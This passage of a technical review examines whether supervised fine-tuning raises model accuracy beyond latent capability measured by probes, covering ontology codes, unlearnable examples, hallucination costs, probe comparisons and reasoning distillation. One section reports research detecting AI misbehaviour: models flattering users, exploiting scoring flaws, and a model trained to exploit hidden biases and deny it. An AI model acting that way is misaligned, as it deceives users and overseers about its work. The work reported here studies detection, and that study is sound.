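Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi borrowed their method from medical research, where survival analysis tracks how long patients live after a treatment. Here a fact "survives" for as long as the model has never answered it correctly. Let $n_i$ be the number of facts still unlearned just before epoch $i$, and $d_i$ the number that the model gets right for the first time at epoch $i$. The Kaplan–Meier estimate of the share still unlearned after epoch $t$ is:

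$$S(t) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \left(1 - \frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

The learning curve is $F(t) = 1 - S(t)$, and its slope gives the gain per epoch. Suppose a model trains on 100 facts and gets 20 right at epoch 1. At epoch 2 it gets 16 of the other 80 right for the first time. Then $S(2) = 0.8 \times 0.8 = 0.64$, and $F(2) = 0.36$, or 36%.

If the model gets 10 of the first 20 facts wrong again at epoch 2, its accuracy at that epoch is only 26%. The curve is still at 36%, because it is a running total of first successes and can never fall. The 71.9% is therefore the share of facts that the model answered correctly after at least one epoch, and its accuracy at epoch 20 may have been lower.

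In a parallel experiment with the Gene Ontology (GO), the model lapsed on 24 of the 43 codes it knew before training, getting each wrong after at least one of the 20 epochs. Codes in the training set were about 90% less likely to lapse at any given epoch than codes outside it. The HPO facts were all in the training set, so accuracy at epoch 20 was probably not far below 71.9%, although the published figures are not enough to confirm this.

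Survival analysis can also compare how quickly a model learns different facts while adjusting for other influences. The hazard is the chance that the model gets a fact right at a given epoch if it never has before. It was about 2.7 times as high for facts the model had latent knowledge of, after adjustment for three measures of how common the fact was. Hazards were also higher for codes that appear often in medical papers and for terms with many disease annotations. The ratios changed during training, so these are averages.

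If commonly annotated facts are easier to learn even after adjustment for what sampling found, some of those in the "no latent knowledge" group probably left traces in the parameters that were too weak to show up in 50 samples. The difference between bringing out a fact and teaching it may then be a matter of degree.

### Trained and held-out codes against the starting ceiling

The starting ceiling for the HPO facts follows from the other figures. For 98.4% of one group and 69.7% of the other to make 71.9% of all 800 facts, about 61 facts must have had latent knowledge, or 8%. If that count leaves out the 22 facts the model already answered correctly, the ceiling is about 10%. (The paper's discussion gives the two groups' shares as 100% and 60%, which would imply a ceiling of 30%, but that fits neither the detailed results nor the sampling figure for the GO codes, which is about 11%.)

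The model answered 71.9% of the trained facts correctly at some point, compared with a starting ceiling of roughly 10%. Forgetting can't plausibly close that gap, because accuracy at epoch 20 would be as low as 10% only if the model had lost about 495 of the 575 facts it had learned.

Taking more than 50 samples would have raised the ceiling, but probably not by enough. A fact with a 1% chance per sample has about a 40% chance of appearing in 50 samples, so if hundreds of the facts had been that likely, sampling would have found far more than 61. A probe might have set a higher ceiling, as probes did for some questions in *Inside-Out*, but Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi did not fit one. They also did not repeat the sampling after training. If they had, the ceiling would have risen along with accuracy, since a model that now ranks the right code first will usually also produce it in 50 samples.

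The result for the held-out GO codes is the reverse:

| | Trained HPO codes | Held-out GO codes, initially wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right in at least one of 50 samples before training | about 8–10% | about 11% |
| Right after at least one epoch | 71.9% | 5.8% |

Only 22 of the 379 codes became correct, half of them by epoch 3. Almost all of the 22 were among the 40 codes with latent knowledge, so the gain stayed below the sampling ceiling. The model also lost some of the 21 held-out codes it had known at the start, so its overall accuracy on held-out codes may hardly have changed.

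A curve of first successes gives a model 20 chances per fact, so lucky guesses could inflate it. But the model had the same 20 chances on the 338 held-out codes without latent knowledge and got almost none of them right. Luck therefore can't explain the 69.7% for trained codes without latent knowledge, even though the two groups come from different vocabularies.

The 71.9% is not a limit on what the model could have learned, because the curve for facts without latent knowledge was still rising late in the run. The scheduled decrease in the learning rate during training may explain part of the slowdown. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi tried no other training settings, but they mention earlier work suggesting that a model can learn nearly every term with up to 100 epochs of training.

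### Training examples that stay unlearned

Even if SFT can write hundreds of arbitrary codes into a model's parameters, it often fails to learn part of its training set. Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn* that, across ten fine-tuning datasets, an average of 15.3% of the training examples remained unlearned after the training loss had levelled off.

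Most of the examples had free-text answers, which are hard to mark consistently, so Xue and colleagues turned them into multiple-choice questions for the test. They kept the trained answer as the correct option and added plausible wrong ones. For example, one training answer defines deep learning as a machine learning method based on neural networks. In the test, the wrong options define it as a rule-based system, a reinforcement learning method and a traditional statistical method. The model still trained on the original free text.

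They ran each question five times and called an example unlearned if the share of right answers was below 0.2, which means all five answers were wrong. (They call the share of right answers "pass@N", but it is not the usual pass@k.) The test is lenient, because a model that guessed at random among four options would get at least one of five right 76% of the time, and those examples would count as learned. The true unlearned share could therefore be well above 15.3%.

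But the multiple-choice test can also underestimate a model's accuracy. A model trained only on free text may answer an open-ended question correctly and still pick the wrong letter. Without a free-text test of the same examples, it is unclear which error is larger.

Xue and colleagues propose five causes: facts the base model lacked, training answers that contradict what it had already learned, contradictions within the fine-tuning data, forgetting examples from early in the run, and too little training on rare or complex patterns. Missing knowledge is the largest category, at 18.7%, and the five shares total only 78%. If these are shares of the unlearned examples, more than four fifths of the failures have another cause or no assigned cause. Most of the 15.3% would then be poor evidence that SFT can't add knowledge.

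To find missing knowledge, the researchers extracted facts from the unlearned examples in the form of subject, relation and object, such as "metformin – treats – type 2 diabetes", and quizzed the base model on them. A fact counted as missing if the model got it right in fewer than 20% of ten runs and its most confident answer out of five was right less than 10% of the time.

Xue and colleagues use a much looser standard for "missing" than Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi do in the ontology study. If the base model has a 10% chance of answering correctly in each sample, 50 samples will almost certainly include a correct answer. Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi would then count the fact as latent knowledge, while Xue and colleagues could easily count it as missing.

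For OLMo-2, whose pretraining text is public, they also searched the text itself. A language model compared 35,000 fine-tuning items with the most relevant passages and found no match for 19.3% of all items and 27.4% of those on professional knowledge. "Missing" here means that the search found no matching passage, which differs from the earlier meanings. A search can overlook a passage that states the fact in different words, and a model can fail to store a fact that its pretraining text did contain.

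Xue and colleagues then tested whether more epochs would help, and compared the extra epochs with continued pretraining, in which the model trains on ordinary documents before SFT. For the continued pretraining, they collected about 20 documents on each missing topic, avoided text from the fine-tuning examples, and mixed the documents with four times as much general text.

| Dataset | SFT, 2 epochs | SFT, 10 epochs | Continued pretraining, then SFT |
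|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (medicine) | 65.3% | 66.8% | 82.1% |
| LegalBench (law) | 62.5% | 63.8% | 80.5% |
| TechFAQ (computing) | 68.1% | 69.5% | 83.6% |
| FinanceBench (finance) | 63.8% | 65.4% | 81.7% |

Fine-tuning for five times as many epochs raised accuracy by no more than 1.6 points on any dataset, while continued pretraining raised it by 15 to 18. Xue and colleagues conclude that gaps in the base model's knowledge have a certain "unlearnability" under SFT.

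It isn't clear what the percentages measure. The table labels them a learn rate, which suggests the share of all training examples that the model learned. If so, the model had not learned about 35% of MedQA after two epochs, more than twice the average unlearned share across the ten datasets. The text instead describes the percentages as coverage of the base model's knowledge gaps. On that reading, two epochs of SFT taught the model 65% of the medical facts it had lacked, which would be strong evidence that SFT can raise accuracy on trained items above the starting ceiling. But the gaps came from examples that SFT had failed to teach, so a 65% success rate would be strange.

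The comparison with continued pretraining also changes both the method and the data. The extra documents give the model new explanations of each topic in varied wording, whereas extra epochs repeat the same examples. Fine-tuning on question-and-answer versions of those documents might have worked as well. Without that control, the results favour richer data but don't show that a model has to learn a fact through pretraining.

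Continued pretraining also lowered OLMo-2-7B's scores on all six general benchmarks that Xue and colleagues report. The drops ranged from 1.2% on a reasoning test to 8.1% on a multilingual exam.

### Why more epochs helped in one study and not the other

The two studies' results differ most after the second epoch. In the ontology study, the model's accuracy on facts it had no latent knowledge of never rose by more than 9.7 points per epoch, so it can have learned at most about 19% of them by epoch 2. At least 50 points of the eventual 70-point gain came later. On MedQA, the model gained 1.5 points between epochs 2 and 10.

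The designs differ in several ways that could matter:

| | Hier and Obafemi-Ajayi | Xue and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training example | A term and its code | Questions and answers in professional subjects |
| Size of training set | 800 facts | 5,621 to 12,873 examples |
| Phrasings per example | 5 | 1 |
| Longest run | 20 epochs | 10 epochs |
| Test | Write the exact code | Choose the trained answer from a list |
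| Counts as learned | Right after any epoch | Right in at least one of five runs after training |

The number of times a fact appears in each epoch depends on how many phrasings of it are in the training data. With five phrasings in the ontology study, each fact appeared five times per epoch and 100 times in all. In the longest MedQA run, which lasted ten epochs, each example appeared ten times. By that count, the run ended at the equivalent of epoch 2 in the ontology study, before most of the learning in that study had happened.

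Repetition alone can't explain the results, because MedQA accuracy was already 65% after two repetitions. The high start and nearly flat curve afterward suggest a mixture of two kinds of example. The model may have already known many answers, or been able to pick them from the list, and so got them right almost at once on the multiple-choice test. The other examples may have needed far more than ten repetitions.

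The subject matter probably contributes as well. A code is one small fact, and the model can learn it without understanding anything else. An answer to a medical exam question may depend on several facts, and a model that lacks most of them has less to connect the answer to. The size of the training set, the learning rate and the choice of model may also matter. All of these explanations are conjecture, because neither study varied any of these factors while holding the others fixed. Testing the 800 codes in a multiple-choice format, or training on MedQA with five phrasings for 20 epochs, would distinguish between some of them.

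A third study somewhat supports the idea that the unlearned share depends on how the model trains. In *Feeling of Knowing in Large Language Models*, Fu, Wu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned the 7B Qwen 2.5 instruction model on 5,000 trivia questions. Five epochs of ordinary SFT raised its accuracy on those questions from 68.0% to 87.4%. The remaining 12.6% is close to the average that Xue and colleagues found, although this model had to write its answers.

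Fu and colleagues then tried another form of SFT on the same questions. They sampled 32 responses per question from the model, corrected any wrong answers, and left the surrounding text unchanged. Only the words of the answer counted towards the loss. After one epoch, accuracy on the trained questions was 96.6%, so most of the 12.6% was learnable. The method changed the number of repetitions, the wording and the loss, and also lowered the learning rate, so it's unclear which change mattered.

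### Unknown facts and the cost of learning them

The strongest evidence against a general "unlearnability" comes from *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024), which Zorik Gekhman led before *Inside-Out*. The paper sorted trivia facts by how reliably a model could already answer questions about them, and counted a fact as unknown if the model never got it right over repeated attempts with different prompts. The model learned the unknown facts much more slowly than the others, but by epoch 50 it had reached 100% accuracy on its training data, including the unknown facts.

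The model learned unknown facts slowly, and learning them made it less accurate on facts it already knew. When the training set consisted entirely of unknown facts, the model's accuracy on held-out facts that it had known well before training was 95.6% if training stopped early and 55.8% if it continued to epoch 50. The model had begun to hallucinate, giving confident false answers to questions it used to get right. The more unknown examples it had learned, the more often this happened.

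Early stopping is the usual way to limit overfitting, in which a model keeps improving on its training data while getting worse on other data. Developers test the model on a validation set during training and keep the version that scores best. In Gekhman's experiments, that version came after 5 to 10 epochs, when the model had learned most of the familiar examples but few of the unknown ones.

Early stopping therefore affects whether SFT appears to raise accuracy on trained facts beyond the model's initial latent capability. A run that stops at the best validation score has mostly reinforced what the model could already do. Further training teaches the model more new facts but makes it less accurate on ones it already knew. Final accuracy on the trained facts alone doesn't show this loss, and always stopping early may lead researchers to conclude that SFT can't teach new facts.

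These experiments used a single model, but later work found similar costs in others. Ye, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge*, trained Llama models for one epoch on facts about places, which they had sorted by how often the base model completed them correctly. With facts that the 8B Llama 3 model had never completed, training on 1,920 examples left its average test accuracy 8.9 points lower than training on 240. The choice of facts mattered at least as much as the number:

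| 1,920 training facts | Accuracy on best-known test facts | Average over all levels of familiarity |
|---|---|---|
| Never completed by the base model | 83.5% | 45.5% |
| Completed 25% to 50% of the time | 90.7% | 57.5% |
| Completed more than 75% of the time | 93.2% | 53.9% |

This damage appeared within one epoch, so limiting the number of epochs does not fully prevent it. The amount of unfamiliar data also matters. Training on unknown facts did very little to improve the model's accuracy on other unknown facts, which was 1.8%.

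Ye and colleagues found that much of the damage was avoidable. They restored the original values of the parameters that fine-tuning had changed most. Undoing up to 90% of the total change did no harm, and in some cases it raised accuracy by more than 10% on both training and test questions. Most of the change was evidently not needed to store the new answers.

In the trivia experiment, ordinary SFT lowered accuracy on held-out questions from 67.2% to 54.6%. After SFT on the model's own corrected responses, held-out accuracy was 67.9%, even though the model learned more of the trained answers. Fu and colleagues also ran factual SFT on seven models under other settings, and held-out accuracy rose by 2 to 12 points in all seven. Learning new facts by SFT therefore often causes forgetting, but it does not have to.

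Researchers have proposed several explanations for the false answers. In *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026), Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues treat them as a by-product of knowledge degrading during training. Their remedy is self-distillation, in which the model learns the new facts while learning to match the output of an earlier copy of itself. By default, they take that copy after the first epoch, when the model has probably learned the format of the task but few of the new facts.

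*Understanding New-Knowledge-Induced Factual Hallucinations in LLMs* (Dang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) reviews earlier experiments which found that after a model learns a new fact, the answer becomes more probable even in unrelated contexts. A model that has just learned a thousand new place names may therefore answer a question about a different place with one of them.

A model may still encode a fact that it gets wrong after fine-tuning. According to *PRISM* (2026), earlier work found that training on poorly stored facts can make a model attend less to the subject of a question and give a generic, plausible answer, even though it still encodes the right one. In that case, output accuracy on old facts would fall while latent capability stayed the same, and a little further training might bring the answers back. The experiments on forgetting described here measured only the models' answers,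 so they can't show how much of the loss is of this kind.

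## Fine-tuned outputs compared with probes on new questions

SFT can raise accuracy on trained questions far above the model's initial ceiling, but results on the withheld ontology codes showed that this may not help on new questions. Exceeding the ceiling on held-out questions would be stronger evidence that SFT can raise accuracy beyond latent capability. The most direct test compares a fine-tuned model's answers with those of a probe of the base model on the same held-out questions.

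### Comparing numbers in two notations

Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026), in *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, asked seven open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters which of two numbers is larger, such as 5.7 × 10² or 580. The models made no errors when both numbers had the same notation. When only one was in scientific notation, they were 50% to 70% accurate, and guessing gives 50%.

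A linear probe fitted on 8,000 mixed pairs did far better on 1,600 held-out pairs. Yuchi and colleagues then fine-tuned each model with LoRA for three epochs on the training pairs and tested its answers on held-out pairs.

| Model | Output before SFT | Probe before SFT (starting ceiling) | Output after SFT | Output after SFT with probe loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 57.8% | 95.6% | 86.7% | 89.7% |
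| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 64.2% | 97.4% | 84.1% | 95.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 50.8% | 98.4% | 94.4% | 94.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 55.1% | 94.8% | 96.4% | 95.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 50.0% | 96.4% | 95.7% | 99.3% |
| OLMo-2 7B | 53.4% | 93.5% | 87.8% | 90.3% |
| Qwen3 8B | 70.0% | 98.9% | 96.2% | 99.0% |

Ordinary SFT left six of the seven models 0.8 to 13.3 points below the starting ceiling. Llama 3.1 passed it by 1.6 points, or 26 questions out of 1,600. That gap is a little over two standard errors if the two scores are independent, which is weak evidence when it happens in one of seven comparisons.

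Much of the improvement came from removing a bias towards one answer position. The prompt used before SFT included one worked example, and Llama 2 always chose the position that had held the right answer in that example. We can therefore learn almost nothing about its grasp of numbers from its 50.8% score.

The last column shows the results when Yuchi and colleagues trained the model and a probe together. They added the probe's loss, multiplied by 0.02, to the ordinary SFT loss, which trains the network to make the comparison easier to read from its activations. With this added loss, Mistral went from 0.8 points below its starting ceiling to 2.9 points above it, a lead of more than five standard errors. Llama 3.1 also stayed above its ceiling, and Qwen3 exceeded its ceiling by two questions.

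The extra loss used the same right answers as ordinary SFT, so Mistral's shortfall after ordinary SFT can't have come from missing information in the training data or from a fixed limit in the model. But Yuchi and colleagues did not report results from a refitted probe, so we can't tell whether the ceiling rose along with Mistral's output. The questions were also all of one synthetic type, with only positive exponents.

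### Reading documents as images

Kawasaki, Tanaka and Nishida (2026), in *Responses Fall Short of Understanding*, did refit their probes. They gave a 32-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model that accepts images and text four kinds of yes/no question. The questions asked about the colours and shapes in a simple picture, the spelling of a word in an image, the type of page element inside a red box, and comparisons within a chart. To keep the questions hard, they used only those a smaller version of the model had got wrong.

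They fine-tuned a separate copy of the model for each task for ten epochs, then tested it on 6,111 chart questions or 10,000 questions of the other kinds. The table shows the results of training all the language layers:

| Task | Output before | Output after | Probe before (starting ceiling) | Probe after (updated ceiling) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours and shapes | 68.0% | 92.3% | 92.8% | 96.6% |
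| Spelling | 54.4% | 68.1% | 79.8% | 84.4% |
| Page elements | 66.5% | 83.4% | 92.9% | 92.9% |
| Charts | 63.3% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 72.2% |

Output accuracy stayed below the starting ceiling on all four tasks. On page elements, output accuracy rose by 17 points while the ceiling hardly changed, as expected if SFT only elicits latent capability. On spelling, the ceiling rose by 4.6 points, about a third as much as output accuracy, so better elicitation probably doesn't account for the whole gain.

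Kawasaki and colleagues also tried training only some layers. On colours and shapes, the best result came from training the middle layers for five epochs and then the lower layers for five more. Output accuracy reached 95.6%, 2.8 points above the starting ceiling, which is far more than chance would explain with 10,000 test questions. The updated ceiling was 98.1%. On charts, the best variant reached 70.3%, about nine questions short of the starting ceiling. No variant passed the starting ceiling on the other two tasks, and the refitted probe was more accurate than the output in every variant on every task.

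Whether SFT passes the starting ceiling can therefore depend on which layers it trains, even with the same model, task and number of epochs. Training only the top 20 layers changed output accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any task, although a linear probe could already recover many of the answers. The learning rate was also very low, and ten epochs came to only about 490 updates if training used all 100,000 questions for a task, so some of the outputs may still have been improving when training stopped.

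The method slightly favours the probes because Kawasaki and colleagues defined the gap using the layer that scored highest on the evaluation questions, without a separate validation set. With so many test questions, this can't have raised the ceilings much, but it could matter on charts, where the shortfall was only nine questions.

*VLMs Need Words* (2026) argues that models that accept images often fail to report details they encode because they lack words for them. It found that such models are much better at matching shapes and faces that they have names for. Fine-tuning on a specific task generalised even better than relying on names. However, a lack of words can't fully explain the results on documents, because "black" and "title" are ordinary words and the model only had to answer yes or no.

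### New relations built from known ones

In the experiment that relabelled continents as animals, Mehri and Schütze asked whether a probe of the base model can predict which tasks a fine-tuned model will do well on. Their 70 relations linked subjects to answers, such as places to their continents and companies to the cities where they have their headquarters.

The training prompts described an invented novel in which every subject has an animal emblem, so the model did not have to learn anything false about the real world. Each fact appeared in four wordings over 20 epochs, or 80 times in all, and the test used a fifth wording. An answer counted as correct if the model scored the right animal higher than every other animal used for that relation.

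Mehri and Schütze measured recall and linear readability before fine-tuning. Recall was the base model's accuracy on the original relation, such as naming the right continent. Linear readability was the accuracy of a probe that predicted the original answer from only 16 numbers summarising the activations at the end of the subject's name. They scored the probe on subjects not used to fit it and subtracted the score for always giving the most common answer.

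They then calculated, separately for each of eleven models, how strongly each measure correlated with held-out accuracy across the 70 relations:

| Measured before fine-tuning | Correlation with held-out accuracy | Correlation after controlling for the other measure |
|---|---|---|
| Linear readability | 0.87 to 0.92 | 0.79 to 0.86 |
| Recall | 0.63 to 0.74 | 0.40 to 0.58 |

The last column gives the correlation that remains after removing what the other measure predicts. Linear readability remained a strong predictor, with a correlation of 0.70 to 0.82, even after Mehri and Schütze controlled for recall, the numbers of answers and training subjects, and how often the subjects appear in a large body of pretraining text. For one model, they replaced the animals with words from 13 other categories, such as artefacts, places and events, and the correlation stayed between 0.91 and 0.93.

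 Three runs with different random pairings of answers and animals also gave almost the same result.

Mehri and Schütze call facts "active" if a model can build on them in this way and "inert" if it can only recall them. Recall is a measure of latent capability, so SFT can fall short of that capability even when accuracy on the trained items is perfect. For example, a base model may name Munich's continent correctly and still fail, after 20 epochs of fine-tuning, to answer with the animal paired with that continent.

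A high correlation between probe accuracy and output accuracy shows that SFT tends to generalise well on relations that a probe reads well, but it doesn't show whether the output is less accurate than the probe. Suppose a probe is 30%, 50% and 70% accurate on three relations. Output accuracies of 20%, 40% and 60%, all lower than the probe's, would give a correlation of exactly 1, and so would 40%, 60% and 80%, which are all higher.

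The design also gives SFT little chance to add missing knowledge. A model can't learn which continent Munich is in from being trained to pair Paris with "crab", so if it lacks that fact, it can only guess. Its success must therefore depend partly on the base model. It is more informative that linear readability predicts success better than recall does. But Mehri and Schütze did not vary readability to test its effect, so some other property of the relations could explain both readability and success.

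Mehri and Schütze also checked whether the fine-tuned models made the same mistakes as the probe. For example, if "zebra" stands for Asia, a model that answers "zebra" for Munich has in effect placed Munich in Asia. They tested whether such answers were among the probe's top three for the subject, and split the credit when several explanations fitted the same error. Across 37,571 errors, the probe's top three answers received 21.5% of the credit, compared with 8.8% when they shuffled the wrong answers among subjects. The base model's own top three received 11.5%, compared with 7.3% after shuffling. The errors matched the probe's top answers more than chance would predict, but nearly four fifths of the credit went to other explanations or to none.

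### When the fine-tuned model beats the probe

In *Split Personality Training*, Dietz, Wale and colleagues (2026) found a case where fine-tuning clearly did better than a linear probe. They trained a LoRA adapter that stays off while a model answers a user. When they then switch it on, the model reviews its answer as an "honest persona" and ends with a verdict of PASS or FAIL. The aim is to catch misbehaviour such as flattering the user or exploiting a flaw in a task's scoring.

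They compared the persona with a linear probe trained to predict the same verdicts from the activations of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model:

| Test examples | Probe | Fine-tuned persona |
|---|---|---|
| Kinds of misbehaviour in the training data | 88.2% | 93.9% |
| Kinds of misbehaviour not in the training data | 81.0% | 90.6% |

The persona's lead was larger on new kinds of misbehaviour, so memorising the training topics can't explain it. But the comparison favoured the persona. It wrote a review before giving its verdict, which let it work through the evidence over many tokens, while the probe computed its verdict from one weighted sum. The persona also trained on full reviews written by a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, while the probe trained only on the verdicts. Dietz and colleagues tried the probe on only three layers, separately and together.

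Another of their experiments suggests that the persona draws on knowledge the model already has. They used a version of Llama 3.3 70B that other researchers had trained to exploit invented biases, such as a supposed preference for answers that mention countries' populations, and to deny doing so. Before the persona training, the model never admitted to exploiting these biases. After it, the best persona flagged 96.6% of the biased answers and passed 95.3% of the clean ones. An ordinary Llama 3.3 reviewing the same answers flagged only 46.1% of the biased ones.

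The persona's training data contained none of the invented biases, yet its reviews often described them correctly, so SFT must have brought out knowledge already in the model. Dietz and colleagues did not compare this persona with a probe, but the result makes elicitation a plausible explanation for the persona's lead in Qwen3 as well. The method worked badly on fabricated statistics unless the training data included examples of them. Dietz and colleagues suggest that a model may not encode an invented figure as false, in which case there would be nothing to elicit.

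An earlier comparison by OpenAI researchers also favoured fine-tuning. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained models from the GPT-4 family on language tasks with two possible answers. Averaged over a set of these tasks, held-out accuracy was:

| Training | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Linear probe of the base model, fitted on correct labels | 72% |
| Fine-tuning on a weaker model's labels, then a new linear probe fitted on correct labels | 78% |
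| Full fine-tuning on correct labels | 82% |

Full fine-tuning beat the probe by ten points. Burns and colleagues conclude that the final activations don't encode the best solution in a completely linear form. They treat the fine-tuned score as the ceiling, describing it as "everything the strong model knows", so by their definition fine-tuning on correct labels could not exceed latent capability.

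The 78% result helps explain the gap. Training on the weaker model's labels, which contained errors, made the right answers easier for a new probe to read and closed six of the ten points. Labels that are wrong on a question can't teach the model the right answer to it. It's more likely that training made the model encode what it already knew about the task in a more linear form. But the weak labels were right often enough to teach the model something about the task, so it may also have learned something new.

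### New capability or a weak probe

When a fine-tuned model beats a linear probe of its base model, either SFT added a capability or the probe missed one the base model already had. A stronger probe can help decide which. If a small neural network fitted to the same activations matches the fine-tuned model, the linear probe was too weak. The network has to be small, though, because a larger one may learn the task from its training labels.

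Without any further training, prompting can test what a model is already able to do. Burns and colleagues found that, for their largest models, five worked examples in the prompt were competitive with full fine-tuning on many of seven language tasks. The models must already have been able to do those tasks, since five examples are far too few to teach them. The probes also read only the final activations, and Kawasaki and colleagues found that the most readable layer was often an earlier one. A weak probe is therefore the better explanation for much of the ten-point gap in the OpenAI study.

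The evidence is less clear for Mistral's number comparisons and for the questions about colours and shapes. In both cases the fine-tuned output was more accurate than a probe fitted on thousands of examples, and on colours and shapes the refitted probe also improved. SFT may have improved the model's calculation, or it may have put an existing result into a form that a linear probe can read. Fitting a small network to the base model's activations would help distinguish these explanations, but neither study reports that comparison.

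### When the new questions are of a different kind

SFT may beat a probe on held-out questions that closely resemble the training data but lose to it on questions that differ considerably. Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution*, showed this with image classifiers on ten pairs of datasets. One dataset in each pair matched the training images, and the other differed from them, for example by containing sketches instead of photographs.

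| Method | Similar images | Different images |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 83% | 66% |
| Full fine-tuning | 85% | 59% |

A made-up network with two inputs shows how this can happen. Its output is $v(b_1x_1 + b_2x_2)$. Pretraining has set $b_1 = b_2 = 1$, and the output weight $v$ starts at 1. The right answer is always $2x_1 + 2x_2$, but $x_2$ is 0 in every training example.

| | $v$ | $b_1$ | $b_2$ | Output when $x_1=1, x_2=0$ | Output when $x_1=0, x_2=1$ |
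|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Linear probe | 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Full fine-tuning | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1 | 2 | 1.41 |
| Right answer | | | | 2 | 2 |

A linear probe can change only $v$. It sets $v$ to 2, which gives the right answer for every input. Full fine-tuning can change all three weights, but $b_2$ has no effect on the training examples, so it never changes. With very small steps, $v$ and $b_1$ grow together until each is about 1.41 and their product is 2. The network then answers the training examples correctly but gives 1.41 instead of 2 on the new kind of input.

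Stopping early doesn't help in this example, because the output for the new input only rises from 1 to 1.41 and never reaches 2. Kumar and colleagues proved a more general version of this result and saw the same pattern in real networks. When the pretrained features were good and the new images differed greatly from the training ones, the fine-tuned network never matched the probe during training. Fine-tuning could do better than the probe when the features were worse or the two datasets were very similar.

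Their remedy was to fit the linear probe first and start full fine-tuning from its weights. In the invented network, $v$ would then start at 2 and the network would already get the training examples right, so fine-tuning would change nothing. On the real datasets, this method was 10 points more accurate than ordinary fine-tuning on images that differed from the training images and 1 point more accurate on similar ones.

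The result may not carry over fully to language models. Kumar and colleagues started with a new, untrained output layer, whereas SFT usually keeps the output layer from pretraining, so the earlier layers may need to change less. In the Qwen3 comparison, the persona lost 3.3 points on new kinds of misbehaviour, while the probe lost 7.2. But the image results show that a model can exceed its starting ceiling on familiar questions and still fall below it on unfamiliar ones.

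### Measuring both after every epoch

None of these studies measured the accuracy of both the model's outputs and a refitted probe on the same held-out questions after every epoch of SFT, and it is unclear whether anyone has. Kawasaki and colleagues report results only before training and after ten epochs. Kumar and colleagues tracked output accuracy during training, but they compared it with a probe of the original network.

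Ravulapalli and Chadha made a similar comparison during pretraining. In one experiment, they tested every public checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B on name-and-task questions. The probe's accuracy rose from 26.1% to 97.2%, while output accuracy reached only 61.0%. The gap between the two grew by about 18 points for every tenfold increase in training. The gap was much smaller in OLMo-2-7B after SFT, but the two models differ in too many ways to attribute the difference to the type of training alone.

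Results from only the start and end of training can hide a good deal. Output accuracy might pass the starting ceiling at epoch 2 and fall back by epoch 10, or it might still be rising when training stops. An experiment that could detect this would have five main steps:

1. Divide the questions into separate sets for fine-tuning the model, fitting the probes, choosing the layer and testing. If the probes and the model train on the same questions, the refitted probes may learn to read memorised answers.
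2. Before training, several times during the first epoch and after every later epoch, measure output accuracy and fit a new linear probe and a new small network to the activations. Apply the original probes unchanged as well.
3. Record which test questions each method gets right, so that gains on individual questions remain visible.
4. Train a second copy of the model on the same questions with shuffled answers. If its refitted probes improve too, the improvement doesn't depend on learning the right answers.
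5. Repeat the whole procedure with several random seeds, and include a second test set of less familiar questions.

About 2,000 test questions would be enough to detect moderate differences. At around 80% accuracy, the standard error on the difference between two independent scores would be about 1.3 points, so a three-point lead would be reasonably good evidence.

The best evidence that fine-tuning added capability would be outputs more accurate than every probe of the base model, along with improved accuracy from probes refitted to the fine-tuned model's middle layers. Refitted probes of the copy trained on shuffled answers would have to show no such improvement. Even then, a better probe of the base model could show that the capability was already there.

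## Skills and reasoning taught by the training examples

A model has to learn facts such as the ontology codes one at a time, but a skill learned on some problems can help it with many others. Developers often teach skills through distillation, in which a stronger model (the teacher) writes out solutions and SFT trains a weaker model (the student) to reproduce them. These solutions may contain steps that the student would rarely or never have written, so distillation is a natural place to look for cases where SFT raises accuracy on held-out questions above the starting ceiling.

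### Large gains from about a thousand examples

In early 2025, two projects got large gains in mathematics from very small datasets. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 questions paired with reasoning from one of Google's Gemini models. They tested it on AIME24, a set of 30 questions from the 2024 round of a US competition for strong high-school students, with whole-number answers from 0 to 999. The model's score rose from 26.7% to 50.0%, and to 56.7% with budget forcing, a technique that controls how long the model reasons before it answers.

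In *LIMO*, Ye, Huang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a model on 817 examples and reported 57.1% on AIME24 and 94.8% on MATH, an easier set of competition problems. Earlier models fine-tuned on about a hundred times as much data had scored 6.5% and 59.2%. The LIMO hypothesis, which extends LIMA's idea from style to reasoning, is that pretraining has already given the model the mathematics it needs and that the examples are "cognitive templates" for using it. Yang (2026), one of the s1 researchers, also concludes in the dissertation *Continually Self-Improving AI* that the reasoning capability is latent in the pretrained weights.

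The s1 data suggests that the student learned a way of working more than it learned mathematics. Only 53.6% of the Gemini solutions were correct, yet the student's score nearly doubled. If it had mainly been learning mathematics from the solutions, so many errors should have done more harm, although a solution with a wrong answer can still contain many sound steps.

### The four tiers of AIME24

In *Climbing the Ladder of Reasoning*, Sun, Zhou and colleagues (2025) examined which questions this kind of training enables a model to solve. They fine-tuned the same Qwen model for five epochs on solutions with correct answers from DeepSeek-R1, a much larger reasoning model. Each fine-tuned model then attempted every AIME24 question eight times.

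The questions fall into four tiers based on how well existing models did on them. The base model was right more than half the time on the 4 easy questions. Models fine-tuned on about 1,000 examples were right more than half the time on another 10 questions, which form the medium tier. Accuracy across all the models was below 10% on the 4 extremely hard questions, and the remaining 12 form the hard tier. The last two rows of the table below are public models that another group trained from the same base.

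| Training examples | Easy | Medium | Hard | Extremely hard | All 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
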